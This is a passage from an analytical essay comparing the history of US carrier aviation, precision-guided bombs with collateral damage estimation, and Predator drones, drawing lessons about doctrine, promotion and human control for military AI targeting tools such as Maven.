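A new manual may not mean that anyone behaves differently. Griffin cites research on Norway, where joint doctrine served purposes that had little to do with fighting. It is therefore safest to record when units changed their practice as well as when someone signed the document. The sample should also include failures, such as weapons that forces tested and rejected, or automatic modes that crews had but left switched off. If it includes only successes, researchers will be able to find support for every explanation, whether it credits a threat, a determined senior officer or inventive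 soldiers in the ranks.

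## Aircraft carriers: practice in exercises and late formal doctrine

The US Navy practised carrier attacks for about 14 years before the Pacific Fleet issued a common doctrine for carrier task forces. In January 1929, aircraft from a single carrier "destroyed" the locks of the Panama Canal in an exercise. The doctrine, known as PAC-10, came out in June 1943, after American and Japanese carriers had fought four major battles. This gap makes the carrier a good test of who starts military change, and the battles show how control changed once admirals could no longer see the fighting.

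### War games before there were carriers

The Navy simulated air battles before it had a fleet of carriers. After the First World War, Admiral William Sims had students at the Naval War College fight simulated battles under detailed rules, which the staff corrected with data from aviators. According to *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation* (van Tol, 1997), officers learned from these games that they needed many aircraft in the air at once, had to strike first, and should make the enemy's carrier their first target.

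Carriers deliver air power in pulses. Battleships can exchange fire for hours, but a carrier launches one load of aircraft and then has to recover, refuel and rearm them. If each aircraft has a 5 percent chance of making the enemy's flight deck unusable, a strike by 14 aircraft succeeds with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51 percent, and a strike by 42 succeeds about 88 percent of the time. The side that waits may therefore lose the use of its flight deck before it can launch.

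The naval historian Friedman (2017), in *Winning a Future War*, gives the games much of the credit for the fleet that beat Japan. Their rules could include better aircraft than the Navy had yet, which annoyed officers in the fleet but let students think a few years ahead. The Navy also learned from the games how fast a war would use up pilots, so it set up large training programmes before it needed them. But van Tol finds no record that Newport studied how to use larger numbers of carriers together in the 1930s, and Friedman himself dates the height of the games' influence to 1930–34.

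### Moffett, Reeves and the law of 1926

The aviators also had a powerful office in Washington. From 1921 the Bureau of Aeronautics drew up the Navy's aircraft budget, set requirements, and controlled the training and to some degree the promotion of aviators (Hone, Friedman and Mandeles, *Innovation in Carrier Aviation*, 2011). Rear Admiral William Moffett ran it until his death in 1933. He stayed long enough to protect officers whose experiments might fail, and he accepted a high rate of damaged aircraft so that training could be realistic.

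In 1925 Moffett arranged for Captain Joseph Reeves, who had been teaching tactics at Newport, to be sent to the fleet's aircraft squadrons. Their only carrier was the *Langley*, a converted coal ship that then operated about 14 aircraft. After each landing, the crew took the aircraft down to the hangar before the next one could land. Reeves had them push it to the front of the deck instead, behind a barrier, so the next one could land at once. If lowering each aircraft to the hangar takes four minutes and pushing it forward takes one, 42 aircraft can land in 42 minutes instead of nearly three hours, by which time the last ones would probably be out of fuel.

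The barrier made this reasonably safe. The bureau reported on 16 June 1926 that the barrier had stopped landing aircraft from crashing into parked ones, according to a naval aviation chronology on HistoryCentral. By 1928 the *Langley* was operating about 42 aircraft. The method still mattered at the Battle of Midway in 1942, where Friedman notes that three American carriers operated as many aircraft as four Japanese ones.

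Eight days after the bureau's report, on 24 June 1926, Congress reserved command of carriers and seaplane tenders for naval aviators and naval aviation observers. Observers took a shorter course, which allowed senior officers such as Moffett and Reeves to qualify without becoming pilots. Others, including William Halsey at 52, learned to fly in middle age. A young officer who chose flying could now hope to command a large ship. An amended version of the rule is still in the U.S. Code's *Title 10, Armed Forces*.

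### The Panama raid and the battle plans

The Navy tested its ideas in yearly exercises called Fleet Problems. For the ninth, in January 1929, it had two large new carriers, *Saratoga* and *Lexington*, and put them on opposite sides. Reeves separated the *Saratoga* and one cruiser from the attacking fleet, circled south, and launched about 70 aircraft at the Panama Canal at dawn on 26 January. The umpires ruled that the raid had wrecked the locks. They also ruled, more than once that day, that the defenders had sunk the *Saratoga*.

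An admiral could fairly conclude from this either that a carrier could strike far from the battleships or that it would soon be lost if it did. The Navy's battle plans reflected the second view. *U.S. Navy Surface Battle Doctrine and Victory in the Pacific* (Trent Hone, 2009) traces them through editions of 1930, 1934 and 1940, all built around a gun battle between lines of battleships. Plan "1L", for example, called for steaming in the same direction as the enemy and firing from 21,000 to 27,000 yards. Carriers stayed on the side of the battleships away from the enemy and provided air cover for the battle line. Separate carrier groups could scout and attack enemy carriers, but mainly to win control of the air for the gun battle.

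Some of the exercises were consistent with the doctrine. A critical account from the U.S. Naval Institute describes the exercises as rehearsals for a decisive battleship action, with carriers scouting to make sure it took place. Part of the doctrine was also right for its time. Van Tol points out that naval aircraft in the 1920s could not carry a bomb that would sink a battleship, and that a torpedo attack was close to suicidal. Without radar, a carrier's best protection was to hide, so it made sense to keep carriers apart.

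PAC-10 came a little over 14 years after the Panama raid of 1929, and the version that covered the whole US Fleet came in February 1944, 15 years after the raid. By the late 1930s, however, carrier dive bombers could carry a 1,000-pound bomb, and measured from then, the doctrine lagged by about five years. An observer in 1929 would have been wrong to treat the Panama raid as proof that carriers already dominated naval war.

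### Britain and Japan

Britain led the world in naval aviation in 1918, and then its government moved the navy's aviators into the new Royal Air Force. The navy did not regain full control of its carrier aircraft until May 1939. Ambitious airmen made their careers in strategic bombing, and the air force opposed larger carrier air groups because they would take aircraft from its own squadrons. HMS *Illustrious*, which entered service in 1940, was designed for 36 aircraft, less than half as many as American carriers of the time could operate.

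Air force control was one cause, and Britain's old carriers were another. Britain had several experimental carriers from the First World War, which counted towards its treaty limit on tonnage. According to Defense Media Network, naval leaders knew the ships were obsolete but doubted that the government would pay to replace them. British officers used these small, old carriers and so came to think small air groups were normal. They were not hostile to aviation, and in November 1940, 21 biplanes from *Illustrious* attacked the harbour at Taranto and torpedoed three Italian battleships.

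Kowner recounts in *Passing the Baton* that Japan built the *Hōshō*, the first ship designed as a carrier to enter service. In April 1941 Japan grouped its main carriers into one fleet, and that December six of them sent about 350 aircraft against Pearl Harbor. No other navy had done anything comparable. Yet Japanese admirals, too, kept their battleships back for a decisive gun battle, and Friedman faults them for training too few replacement pilots.

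Massing carriers was also less clearly an advance than it now seems. At Midway the Japanese carriers sailed close together without radar, and American dive bombers fatally damaged three of them within minutes. Japan had left another large carrier, the *Zuikaku*, at home because she had lost too many aircraft in the previous battle. The ship herself was undamaged, but the Japanese did not give her another carrier's squadrons. The Americans had filled out the *Yorktown*'s air group for Midway mostly with aircraft from the *Saratoga*'s.

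### Who made the decisions in a carrier battle

In a gun battle, an admiral could turn his whole line with one signal and watch the result. In a carrier battle, he chose when to launch and roughly where to send the aircraft. He relied heavily on an air staff to work out ranges, fuel and where the enemy would be in two hours. Once the aircraft had left, they usually kept radio silence, and he had little influence over the attack.

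On 4 June 1942, the Japanese carriers at Midway were not where the American staff expected. Lieutenant Commander Wade McClusky, leading the dive bombers from the *Enterprise*, made two decisions without any admiral taking part. He kept searching although he was running low on fuel, and when he saw a Japanese destroyer hurrying north, he followed its course to the carriers.

The pilots also relied on rules they had agreed beforehand. When two squadrons found two carriers, the leading squadron was supposed to take the farther one, so that nobody had to discuss it by radio. McClusky, who had spent most of his career in fighters, dived on the nearer carrier, and nearly everyone else followed. Lieutenant Richard Best noticed the mistake, pulled out with two other aircraft and hit the farther carrier, the *Akagi*, with a bomb that doomed her. The *Akagi* was lost because Best saw that the others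 had not followed the rule and corrected for it, though *Midway* (Wildenberg 2005) plausibly credits the victory as a whole to better doctrine rather than luck.

Control of air defence moved to a different group of people, the fighter-direction officers. From the winter of 1940, American observers on British carriers saw specially trained officers use radar to direct fighters towards incoming aircraft. Hone and colleagues report that Halsey tested the method in exercises in July and August 1941. After the battles of 1942, the Navy made a room for this work, the combat information center, part of its routine. A fighter-direction officer watched the radar plot and told pilots which way to fly and how high. In the Battle of the Philippine Sea in June 1944, a reserve lieutenant, Joseph Eggert, coordinated the fighters of 15 carriers. His admiral could overrule him but rarely had time to form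 a separate view.

### PAC-10

Before 1943, the commander of each squadron or small task force wrote his own instructions for battle. This worked well when ships had trained together. In November 1942, off Guadalcanal, commanders led ships that had barely operated together into action, and the losses were severe. The Pacific Fleet tried to fix the problem with bulletins and letters, but Trent Hone found that these soon overlapped and contradicted each other.

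In April 1943, Admiral Chester Nimitz appointed a board to revise the fleet's cruising instructions. Three of its first four members were surface officers, and the fourth, Captain Apollo Soucek, was an aviator. The board went well beyond its orders and produced a new manual, PAC-10, in about two months, compared with the 300 days the Joint Staff now allows for a revision. The manual gave small forces the kind of coded battle plans that the main fleet had used for years. It was meant to let ships from different commands "join at sea on short notice" without exchanging long instructions.

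PAC-10 also set out the basic pattern for task forces of two large and two light carriers. It left commanders to decide whether to keep carriers together or separate them. CIMSEC's *Need a New Idea?* quotes the manual's explanation that no "single rule can be formulated to fit all contingencies". Fighting off the Japanese base at Truk in February 1944 soon showed that the manual worked. Admiral Raymond Spruance sent two battleships, two cruisers and four destroyers after five escaping ships, and they sank four of them, though the group had never trained together.

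Flight leaders and fighter directors were now making battle decisions that their superiors had once made, under rules set by the fleet instead of by individual commanders. For the brigade with the truck-finding software, the equivalent would be an Army-wide rule requiring the second look, which its commander could no longer drop by signing a line in the SOP.

The written manual came late partly because the old Navy had hardly needed one. The National Interest's *Air Power Goes Sailing* quotes the historian David Rosenberg on an officer corps that preferred shared experience to written doctrine. By November 1943, most of the ships in Spruance's force were new, most of their officers were reservists, and many of the sailors had never been to sea, so they had no shared experience to draw on.

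### Rosen and his critics

The five facts proposed for comparing cases look like this for American carriers:

| Fact to record | US carriers |
|---|---|
| First combat use | Raids on Japanese-held islands, February 1942 |
| First formal doctrine | A supporting role in the battle plans of 1930; common doctrine for carrier task forces in June 1943 |
| Who controlled promotion | The Navy, with influence from the Bureau of Aeronautics; Congress reserved carrier commands in 1926 |
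| Who made the firing decision before and after | Before, the admiral of the battle line; afterwards, flight leaders chose ships to attack and fighter directors chose raids to intercept |
| What forced the change | Distance, radar, the pace of the Pacific offensive and the flood of new crews |

The dates fit Rosen's view that military change comes only after a new route to promotion. The route opened in 1926, while the Navy was still arguing about what carriers were for, so it was not just a reward for a method already adopted. It also supplied the Navy with commanders such as Marc Mitscher, a pilot since 1916, who led the fast carriers in 1944.

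But Spruance, Mitscher's superior, was not an aviator, and neither were most of the people who wrote PAC-10. The Navy put carriers at the centre of its fleet under a mixture of pilots and surface officers. Friedman argues that this happened because Newport had taught all its students to fight with aircraft, and all but one of the Navy's admirals in December 1941 had studied there. So a service that educates its existing officers may be able to change faster than Rosen's account implies.

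Other scholars give more credit to the attack on Pearl Harbor, which left the Pacific Fleet with few usable battleships. In *Replacing Battleships with Aircraft Carriers in the Pacific in World War II*, Thomas Hone (2013) rejects as a myth the idea that existing doctrine made it simple to substitute carriers for battleships. The losses help explain why admirals relied on carriers in early 1942, but not why Spruance built his first offensive around them in November 1943, when he had at least 12 battleships. The Navy had also ordered 11 large *Essex*-class carriers in 1940, before it lost any battleships.

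The treaty of 1922 matters mainly because it gave the Navy its two big carriers, both begun as battle cruisers. It may also have saved money that would have gone to a battleship race. It cannot explain much about how officers used the ships. Van Tol sees no good evidence that the United States would have built more carriers without the treaty.

Civilian politics is the stronger alternative to Rosen's explanation. Congress passed the 1926 law after a presidential board recommended it, during a public quarrel over General Billy Mitchell's campaign for air power. President Roosevelt later pushed for more carriers when the Navy's own building plans favoured battleships. In Britain, politicians also took the decisive step, but it set naval aviation back. Posen's version of this explanation fits 1926 poorly, though, because no foreign threat alarmed Congress that year. On balance, civilians opened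 the career path, naval officers used it to learn what carriers could do, and the war determined when they wrote those lessons into formal doctrine.

### What could carry over to AI

The most useful lesson for someone judging a force today is to read its exercise reports before its manuals. Exercises can also test software that does not exist yet, as the Newport games tested aircraft that had not yet been built. A headquarters could rehearse with ten times its present number of proposed targets and count how many wrong ones its staff approve. The exercise would need umpires as willing to record failures as those who ruled the *Saratoga* sunk.

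The arrival of newcomers may also be a useful warning sign. If the carrier case is a guide, a service will write common rules for targeting software once the people who learned by experimenting with it are a minority of its users. Maven had about 20,000 users by 2025, so it has probably passed that point.

AI software can spread much faster than carriers did. The *Essex* took 20 months from the laying of its keel to entering service, and for most of the interwar years the Navy had only two large carriers. Few people could misuse them, and officers had more than a decade to find out how they failed. A contractor can send a new version of a targeting program to every headquarters in a day. But software is also much cheaper to test, so the Army has a poor excuse if it blames a shortage of equipment for not measuring how often its analysts catch a wrong target, though that was a fair reason for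 the Navy not to practise with several carriers.

The shift in control is the weakest part of the analogy. Admirals lost control of the attack to McClusky and Best, who could see the enemy ships and had trained for years to judge them. Eggert was more like the analyst with the truck, because he depended on a plot of what the radar showed. But his fighter pilots usually saw the aircraft before they fired and could report that he had sent them after the wrong ones. The analyst may get no such report from a missile sent to the truck beside the farm.

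## Precision-guided munitions: new procedures and a different decision-maker

A pilot dropping unguided bombs picked the aim point by eye and often saw roughly where the bombs landed. As guided bombs spread, much of the choice of aim point moved to people outside the aircraft, including analysts, lawyers and senior officers. Commanders later returned some of those decisions to lower ranks to keep up with moving targets.

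### From the Thanh Hoa bridge to Iraq

The standard example of what guidance achieved is the Thanh Hoa bridge, on North Vietnam's main supply route south. Vietnam War Commemoration's *Attempts To Destroy The Thanh Hoa Bridge* records a failed first attack by 79 aircraft on 3 April 1965. Watts (2007), in *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks*, reports that by 1968 US aircraft had flown about 870 sorties against it. They had lost 11 aircraft, and no span had fallen. On 13 May 1972, 14 F-4s dropped 24 laser-guided bombs and knocked one span off its support. (Air University dates this to April, but by Watts's account cloud ruled out laser-guided bombs on the April raid.)

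A laser-guided bomb steers towards the light reflected from a laser beam that someone holds on the target. In the first combat trial, in 1968, more than half of 76 bombs scored direct hits. Pilots dive-bombing heavily defended targets with unguided bombs were landing only half of them within 500 feet. The results of the 1972 raid slightly overstate the new weapon's effectiveness, because the same aircraft also dropped 48 unguided bombs and the North Vietnamese soon had trucks crossing again.

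| War | Guided share of munitions | Guided weapons used |
|---|---|---|
| Southeast Asia, 1962–73 | About 0.3% by weight at most, counting only laser-guided bombs | No comparable count |
| Gulf War, 1991 | About 8% | 17,162 |
| Kosovo, 1999 | About 29% to just over a third | 6,708 |
| Iraq, 2003 | About 68% | 17,799 |

The shares for 1991 and 2003 come from *Military Operations* (2004), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors. The counts come from Watts's *Six Decades of Guided Munitions* (2006). For Kosovo, the Pentagon said slightly more than a third of 23,000 bombs and missiles were guided, while Watts's count gives 29 percent. The guided share did not rise steadily. A Pentagon official quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine put it at over 90 percent of US ordnance in the short Bosnian campaign of 1995.

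If the 17,162 guided weapons were 8 percent of the total, the 1991 total was about 215,000. Government Executive's *Air force assesses impact of Iraq campaign* (2003) gives a total of 29,199 for 2003. The guided share therefore rose mainly because US forces dropped far fewer unguided bombs. But they also used guided weapons faster, at about 590 a day in 2003 compared with 400 in 1991, and each one needed an aim point.

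GAO calculated in 1997 that each target destroyed in the Gulf War had taken an average of 11 tons of guided munitions and 44 tons of unguided ones. This contradicted the claim by the Pentagon and its contractors that guided weapons destroyed one target per bomb.

### Two decades of reluctance

The US Air Force had a working guided bomb in 1968 but did not commit to such weapons until after 1991. Watts suspects that pilots' pride was one reason. Fighter squadrons ranked their members by skill in manual dive-bombing, which guided bombs made less important. The F-16's bombing computer also made unguided bombs look nearly as good as guided ones on practice ranges, where pilots released them from low altitude. Over Iraq, pilots often flew much higher to avoid ground fire. Watts calculated that an aiming error that caused a 25-foot miss from 3,500 feet would cause a 127-foot miss from 18,000 feet.

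Other doubts were better founded. General John Vogt, whose aircraft had used laser-guided bombs successfully in 1972, pointed out that Europe was dark or cloudy for much of the year. Watts accepts the point but faults Vogt for not looking for ways around the problem.

| Fact to record | Guided bombs |
|---|---|
| First combat use | Laser-guided bombs in 1968; radio-controlled German bombs in 1943 |
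| First formal doctrine | Hard to date; joint rules on estimating civilian harm existed by 2007 |
| Who controlled promotion | The Air Force, whose fighter squadrons prized manual dive-bombing |
| Who made the firing decision before and after | Before, aircrew picked the aim point by eye; afterwards, staffs supplied many aim points and senior officers approved the riskier strikes |
| What forced the change | Air defences, political limits on bombing and success in the 1991 war |

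This case fits Rosen's theory poorly, since Watts describes no new route to promotion before the Air Force changed its mind. It doesn't fit Horowitz's well either. A rich air force should have adopted laser kits quickly, because they were fairly cheap and fitted existing aircraft. Kier's emphasis on culture fits the delay better, though the weather also explains some of it.

### From the cockpit to the operations centre

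A laser-guided bomb needs someone who can see the target. The satellite-guided bomb, which US forces first used in 1999, flies to a set of coordinates, so the crew can release it from miles away, above cloud, and go on to the next target. If the coordinates are for the wrong building, accurate guidance will take the bomb to that building.

Several people may handle the coordinates before they reach the weapon. GAO describes how controllers on the ground in Afghanistan read them to the aircrew over the radio. The aircrew wrote them on boards strapped to their knees, read them back and entered them into the weapon, a step that could take 51 keystrokes. The crew could catch a copying error, but was much less likely to notice that the controller had picked the wrong house.

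For planned targets, targeting work moved further from the aircraft. During the Kosovo war, the air operations centre was in Vicenza, Italy. Video from a Predator drone went through England to analysts in the United States and then back to controllers over Kosovo, who passed the target to a waiting aircraft. Lawyers reviewed targets, and allied governments wanted a say in choosing them. GAO's *Kosovo Air Operations* (2001) found that keeping the alliance together led to departures from US doctrine that troubled many American commanders.

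All these reviewers could still share the same error. On 7 May 1999 an American B-2 dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The bombs hit where the crew had aimed them, but the CIA had mistaken the embassy for a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases that should have exposed the mistake listed the embassy's old address. The crew had little chance of catching the error, as at the school in Minab 27 years later.

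### Collateral damage estimation

Once bombs usually landed where staff intended, it became practical to estimate what else they would damage. Rules for these estimates existed by 2007, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) combined them with the rules on places forces must not strike. The Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a briefing for lawyers, lists the instruction governing the estimation method alongside the Pentagon's law of war programme and a separate review for sensitive targets.

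The method has five levels, and staff stop at the first one where no civilian building lies within the weapon's expected radius of harm. Suppose the target is a militia radio post with a school 150 metres away, a shop at 60, a workshop at 35 and a house at 25. The radii below are invented.

| Level | What staff assume | Radius | Civilian buildings inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial check | A valid target, and any conventional weapon | 250 m | All four |
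| 2. General assessment | Guided weapons only | 100 m | Shop, workshop, house |
| 3. Choice of weapon | One particular 500-pound guided bomb | 40 m | Workshop, house |
| 4. Refinement | The same bomb with a delayed fuse, so that it bursts underground | 30 m | House |
| 5. Casualty estimate | Nothing more will shrink the radius, so staff count people | 30 m | House |

The house has 200 square metres of floor space. Suppose the planning tables assume one person per 25 square metres at night and one per 100 by day. Suppose also that the blast would kill or injure half of the people inside. The estimate is then 200 ÷ 25 × 0.5 = 4 casualties at night, and 200 ÷ 100 × 0.5 = 1 by day.

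The rank needed to approve the strike depends on the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill In Syria* defines this value as the number of civilian casualties an operation can sustain without approval from senior military leaders. With a cut-off of 2, the local commander could approve the daytime strike but would need approval from senior leaders for the night strike.

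The threshold gives that commander a reason to wait for daylight or use a smaller bomb, both good results. It also gives the staff a reason to apply the daytime table at dusk. If the family has taken in relatives and 20 people are home at noon, the estimate is still 1, but the likely toll is 10.

The cut-off is not a legal limit. A strike below it can still be unlawful if the expected harm is excessive compared with the military gain, and a senior officer can approve a strike above it. Savage's *Q&A with the Pentagon about Battle Damage Assessments* quotes the department as saying its standards are often much stricter than the law of war requires.

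The Pentagon removed the cut-off from doctrine in 2018, according to Defense Daily. Some commanders had found that it delayed strikes they wanted to make. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch argued that without a number "or something like that", nothing forces officers to discuss how much civilian harm is acceptable. She is probably right about planned strikes, where officers have time for that discussion. But a fixed number can also end the discussion early if staff treat every strike with an estimate below it as cleared.

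The estimation method itself is still in use. A syllabus that the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) published in August describes a qualification course with casualty worksheets, practical exercises and a target of 15 students per instructor. The people who estimate how many civilians a bomb will hurt therefore have a published course to pass, but analysts who use Maven to choose the target do not appear to have one.

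### Time-sensitive targets and delegation

Serbian forces in Kosovo hid their vehicles, moved at night and mixed with civilian traffic, so a target could be gone before aircraft following the daily plan reached it. The Department of Defense's report on the war describes "flex targeting", in which the operations centre sent aircraft already in the air to new targets, some of which drones had found. Government Executive reports that in Iraq in 2003, US commanders changed the missions of 686 aircraft to go after mobile targets. About 156 other missions went after suspected leaders, terrorists or weapons of mass destruction.

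Better communications moved authority both up and down the chain of command. GAO found senior leaders increasingly involved in operations, while small units got information that once stayed at headquarters. In Afghanistan, special forces marked targets themselves, and Predator drones sent live video directly to nearby gunships. Central Command officials told GAO that extra approvals had slowed some strikes in Iraq but that targeting was faster overall, though they had kept no statistics to support this.

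Human Rights Watch found that all 50 acknowledged strikes on Iraqi leaders in 2003 missed the intended person, and that the strikes killed dozens of civilians. The military had located some of these leaders through their satellite phones, which gave a position only to within about 100 metres. Even a bomb accurate to ten metres could therefore land about 100 metres from the leader.

The campaign against Islamic State began under tight control. BuzzFeed News reports a cut-off value of zero, so any strike expected to cause a civilian casualty needed higher-level approval. This limit covered only expected casualties, so it could not protect civilians whom nobody expected to be there. A strike at Hatra in Iraq breached the standard, and was only the second in 15 months of bombing for which the coalition admitted killing civilians.

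From late 2016, as the fighting moved into cities, the coalition's commander let lower-ranking officers approve more strikes. The New York Times reported in 2021 that one secret American cell, Talon Anvil, went further and eventually let the senior enlisted soldier on shift approve attacks. Former members and other officials said the cell often classed its strikes as self-defence, which let it skip much of the usual vetting. Self-defence rules are meant for troops under fire who cannot wait for legal review, but they can be read loosely enough to cover much of an offensive.

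The brigade commander could follow either precedent with the truck. If he treats the parked truck as a planned target, his staff have time to run an estimate and count the people in the farmhouse, but they may get only a few minutes if he calls it time-sensitive because it might drive away.

### Weapons that choose after launch

Some guided weapons have long picked their own target within a limited area, often called a basket. The US Navy's Mark-24 torpedo, which it called a "mine" for secrecy, scored its first kill in May 1943. An aircraft's crew chose where to drop it, aiming for the spot where a German submarine had just dived. The torpedo then detected propeller noise and steered towards it, for up to ten minutes and about 4,000 yards. Watts credits American crews with 31 submarines sunk and 15 damaged in 142 attacks.

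Watts attributes the quick acceptance of homing torpedoes to the target's movement and the lack of a good alternative. A submerged submarine can turn, dive or climb, so a torpedo running straight at a fixed depth has almost no chance of hitting it. Tank crews, whose guns still worked well, never switched to guided missiles for fighting other tanks. The target's movement and the available alternatives are more useful for forecasting adoption than technical quality alone, since laser-guided bombs were better than the alternative in 1968 but were not adopted right away.

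The Navy's CAPTOR mine, which entered service around 1980, lengthened the gap between the human decision and the attack. It was a torpedo in a capsule moored to the seabed. The crew that laid it might be gone for weeks before its sensors picked out a submarine and released the torpedo. People controlled it by choosing where to lay it and keeping friendly submarines away.

Anti-radar missiles home in on radar transmissions. A pilot can fire one at a radar that is already operating, or towards a suspected site in case the radar switches on. The missile detects a type of signal but cannot distinguish who is sending it. In March 2003, a Patriot battery's radar in Iraq locked onto an American F-16, which fired an anti-radar missile and damaged the radar. Nobody was hurt, but Patriot crews shot down two friendly jets in the same fortnight.

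These weapons were in routine use long before the Pentagon had a policy on autonomy, and Directive 3000.09 largely accommodates them. Homing munitions sent after a chosen target count as semi-autonomous. The directive excludes mines, so it would not govern a new CAPTOR. An anti-radar missile is harder to classify if the pilot sends it after any radar of a certain type rather than a chosen one.

Defenders of autonomous weapons can fairly say that forces have let machines make the final choice of target for over 80 years. The precedent is strongest where the weapon searches a small area for a short time and no civilians are present. Few people other than submarine crews are deep underwater, and few civilians operate air-defence radars. An attack on the truck beside the farm meets none of these conditions unless the brigade limits the weapon to a small area and a short search.

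There is some precedent on land. According to Human Rights Watch, US aircraft dropped bombs carrying 3,520 "skeets" in Iraq in 2003, small warheads that each scan the ground for a vehicle's heat and fire at it. The Air Force also tested LOCAAS, a small cruise missile meant to search a wider area and recognise vehicles by shape, but never fielded it. Watts blames a cultural reluctance to field autonomous systems more than inadequate technology. That reluctance looks reasonable for a weapon that had to tell vehicles apart without a person checking.

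### Tighter control or more strikes with less scrutiny

Some of the human control over bombing came before guided bombs. The Department of Defense's *Gradualism on Trial*, an Air Force history, says that a political ban on full use of B-52 area bombing in Vietnam helped stimulate the search for precision. Guided bombs then let commanders insist on a particular building and a particular fuse, and forces built a system of estimates and approvals around them. This history therefore only partly supports the optimistic view of military AI that better technology brings tighter human control.

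Watts notes that precision also opened up targets that the rules of engagement had put off limits. In June 1972 American aircraft used laser-guided bombs to destroy the generators at the Lang Chi hydroelectric plant without breaching the dam beneath them. Each strike could be safer than an unguided one, but more strikes were permitted.

Official claims about civilian harm deserve some suspicion because they may count only the weapons that missed. In *Kosovo After-Action Review*, Cohen and Shelton (1999) called the Kosovo campaign the most precise air campaign in history, with the lowest collateral damage. The Pentagon had said in June that only 20 of its 23,000 bombs and missiles went astray and caused collateral damage. Human Rights Watch counted about 500 civilian deaths in 90 incidents. Some of the difference comes from weapons that accurately hit wrongly chosen targets. RAND's *Operation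 Allied Force* adds that pilots sometimes had trouble telling military convoys from refugees because they bombed from 15,000 feet or higher to avoid ground fire.

The best evidence for tighter control comes from Afghanistan, where the orders changed while the weapons stayed much the same. In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal told his forces to limit air strikes on houses, and to withdraw from a fight where they safely could. Civilian deaths from air strikes, as counted by the UN mission there, fell from 552 in 2008 to 359 in 2009 and 171 in 2010, even though more foreign troops were arriving. Other things changed too, including where the troops fought, but a fall of more than two-thirds in two years is hard to explain without the orders.

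The campaign against Islamic State is the best evidence for the pessimistic reading. Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq for *The Uncounted* (2017) and found that one in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Many of those strikes came before approval was delegated to lower-ranking officers in late 2016, so that change cannot be the whole explanation. Poor intelligence and weak investigation afterwards probably mattered at least as much.

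Each reading is right about a different kind of strike. Planned attacks on fixed targets have gained reviewers since Vietnam, although Minab shows that the reviewers can all rely on one old record. Attacks on fleeting targets have often lost reviewers as forces learned to find such targets faster. GAO found that damage assessment in Iraq in 2003 could not keep up with operations, so commanders were often slow to learn what they had hit. If a force adds AI to the search for targets without adding people to check the results, assessment is likely to fall further behind.

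## Drones: from Predator to Autonomous Warfare Command

Drones carry no crew and let people thousands of miles away watch a target for a whole day. They came into wide use in two waves. From the 1990s, the United States flew a fairly small number of large drones such as the Predator, and senior officers could follow almost any strike they chose. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukrainian soldiers began flying so many cheap drones that no general could watch more than a tiny share of them.

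### Predator's route around the normal system

An American military service normally writes down what it needs and then spends years buying it. Predator skipped most of this process. In January 1994 the Pentagon ordered the drone under a new scheme for demonstrating technology, which let commanders try a machine before any service had committed to it. It first flew that July and was flying surveillance over Bosnia a year later. *Predator* (Whittle, 2014) traces the design to Abraham Karem, an engineer whose company had gone bankrupt trying to sell drones to the military.

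The Air Force took charge of Predator in 1996. Its chief of staff, General Ronald Fogleman, wanted qualified pilots to fly it, partly because the Army had crashed many of its own drones. The aircraft carried only cameras, so in Kosovo in 1999 its crews had to pass targets to other aircraft, which often arrived after the target had left. In 2000 General John Jumper, a fighter pilot who ran Air Combat Command, asked for a missile on the drone. Government lawyers took months to conclude that an armed drone would not break a 1987 treaty on ground-launched missiles. Predator fired its first missile in flight in a February 2001 test.

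Officials had still not settled who should fire the weapon. The 9/11 Commission reports that a week before the attacks of September 2001, CIA director George Tenet questioned whether his agency should operate an armed drone. On 7 October, the first night of the war in Afghanistan, an Air Force crew in a trailer at CIA headquarters followed a convoy that they believed was carrying the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar. *The Story of America's Very First Drone Strike* (Woods, 2015) recounts that General Tommy Franks, in Florida, decided against bombing the building the men had entered. The Predator then fired at a vehicle outside, and Omar escaped. The generals running the air war from Saudi Arabia were watching the same video but did not know the shot was coming.

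The services published a shared manual of tactics, techniques and procedures for unmanned aircraft in August 2006, nearly five years after that strike. A 1993 joint manual had dealt mainly with reconnaissance.

### Gates, the pilots and their promotions

By 2008 commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan wanted far more drone video than the Air Force was supplying. In April Defense Secretary Robert Gates told Air Force officers that getting more surveillance into the wars had been "like pulling teeth". He set up a task force to speed up the effort. In June he dismissed the service's civilian head and its chief of staff. His official reason was careless handling of nuclear weapons, but he had also clashed with them over drones. The new chief, General Norton Schwartz, had flown transport and special operations aircraft, while his recent predecessors had mostly flown fighters.

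Some of the reluctance was reasonable. Predator was slow, crashed often and would not have lasted long against modern air defences. Sending pilots to ground stations also left fewer to fly the aircraft that might have survived.

The rule that operators must be pilots was harder to defend. The Army let enlisted soldiers operate its drones, and software handled take-off and landing on its larger Gray Eagle. The Air Force used officers trained on crewed aircraft, who landed Predator by hand using a camera in its nose. Under Schwartz it began training some officers to fly only drones, and in 2010 it gave them their own career field. In 2015 it opened one unarmed surveillance drone to enlisted pilots. GAO (2014), in *Actions Needed to Strengthen Management of Unmanned Aerial System Pilots*, put the average cost of training a drone pilot at $65,000, against $557,000 for a pilot of crewed aircraft.

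GAO also found that the Air Force had more than tripled its active-duty drone pilots since 2008, yet had promoted them at below-average rates on 20 of 24 officer promotion boards since 2006. Air Force officials said this was partly because squadron commanders told to give up a pilot for drone duty had often given up a weaker one. The service recruited only about 110 of the 179 new drone pilots it wanted in 2013. By early 2015 it was losing around 240 a year and training about 180, and it responded with higher pay and bonuses. GAO reported in 2019 that promotion rates had risen and were similar to those of other pilots, but a year later it still found too few crews.

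The crew shortage mattered as much for human control as the careers did, because a tired crew on its sixth long shift in a row is less likely to question what an analyst says about a truck.

### Rules from the White House

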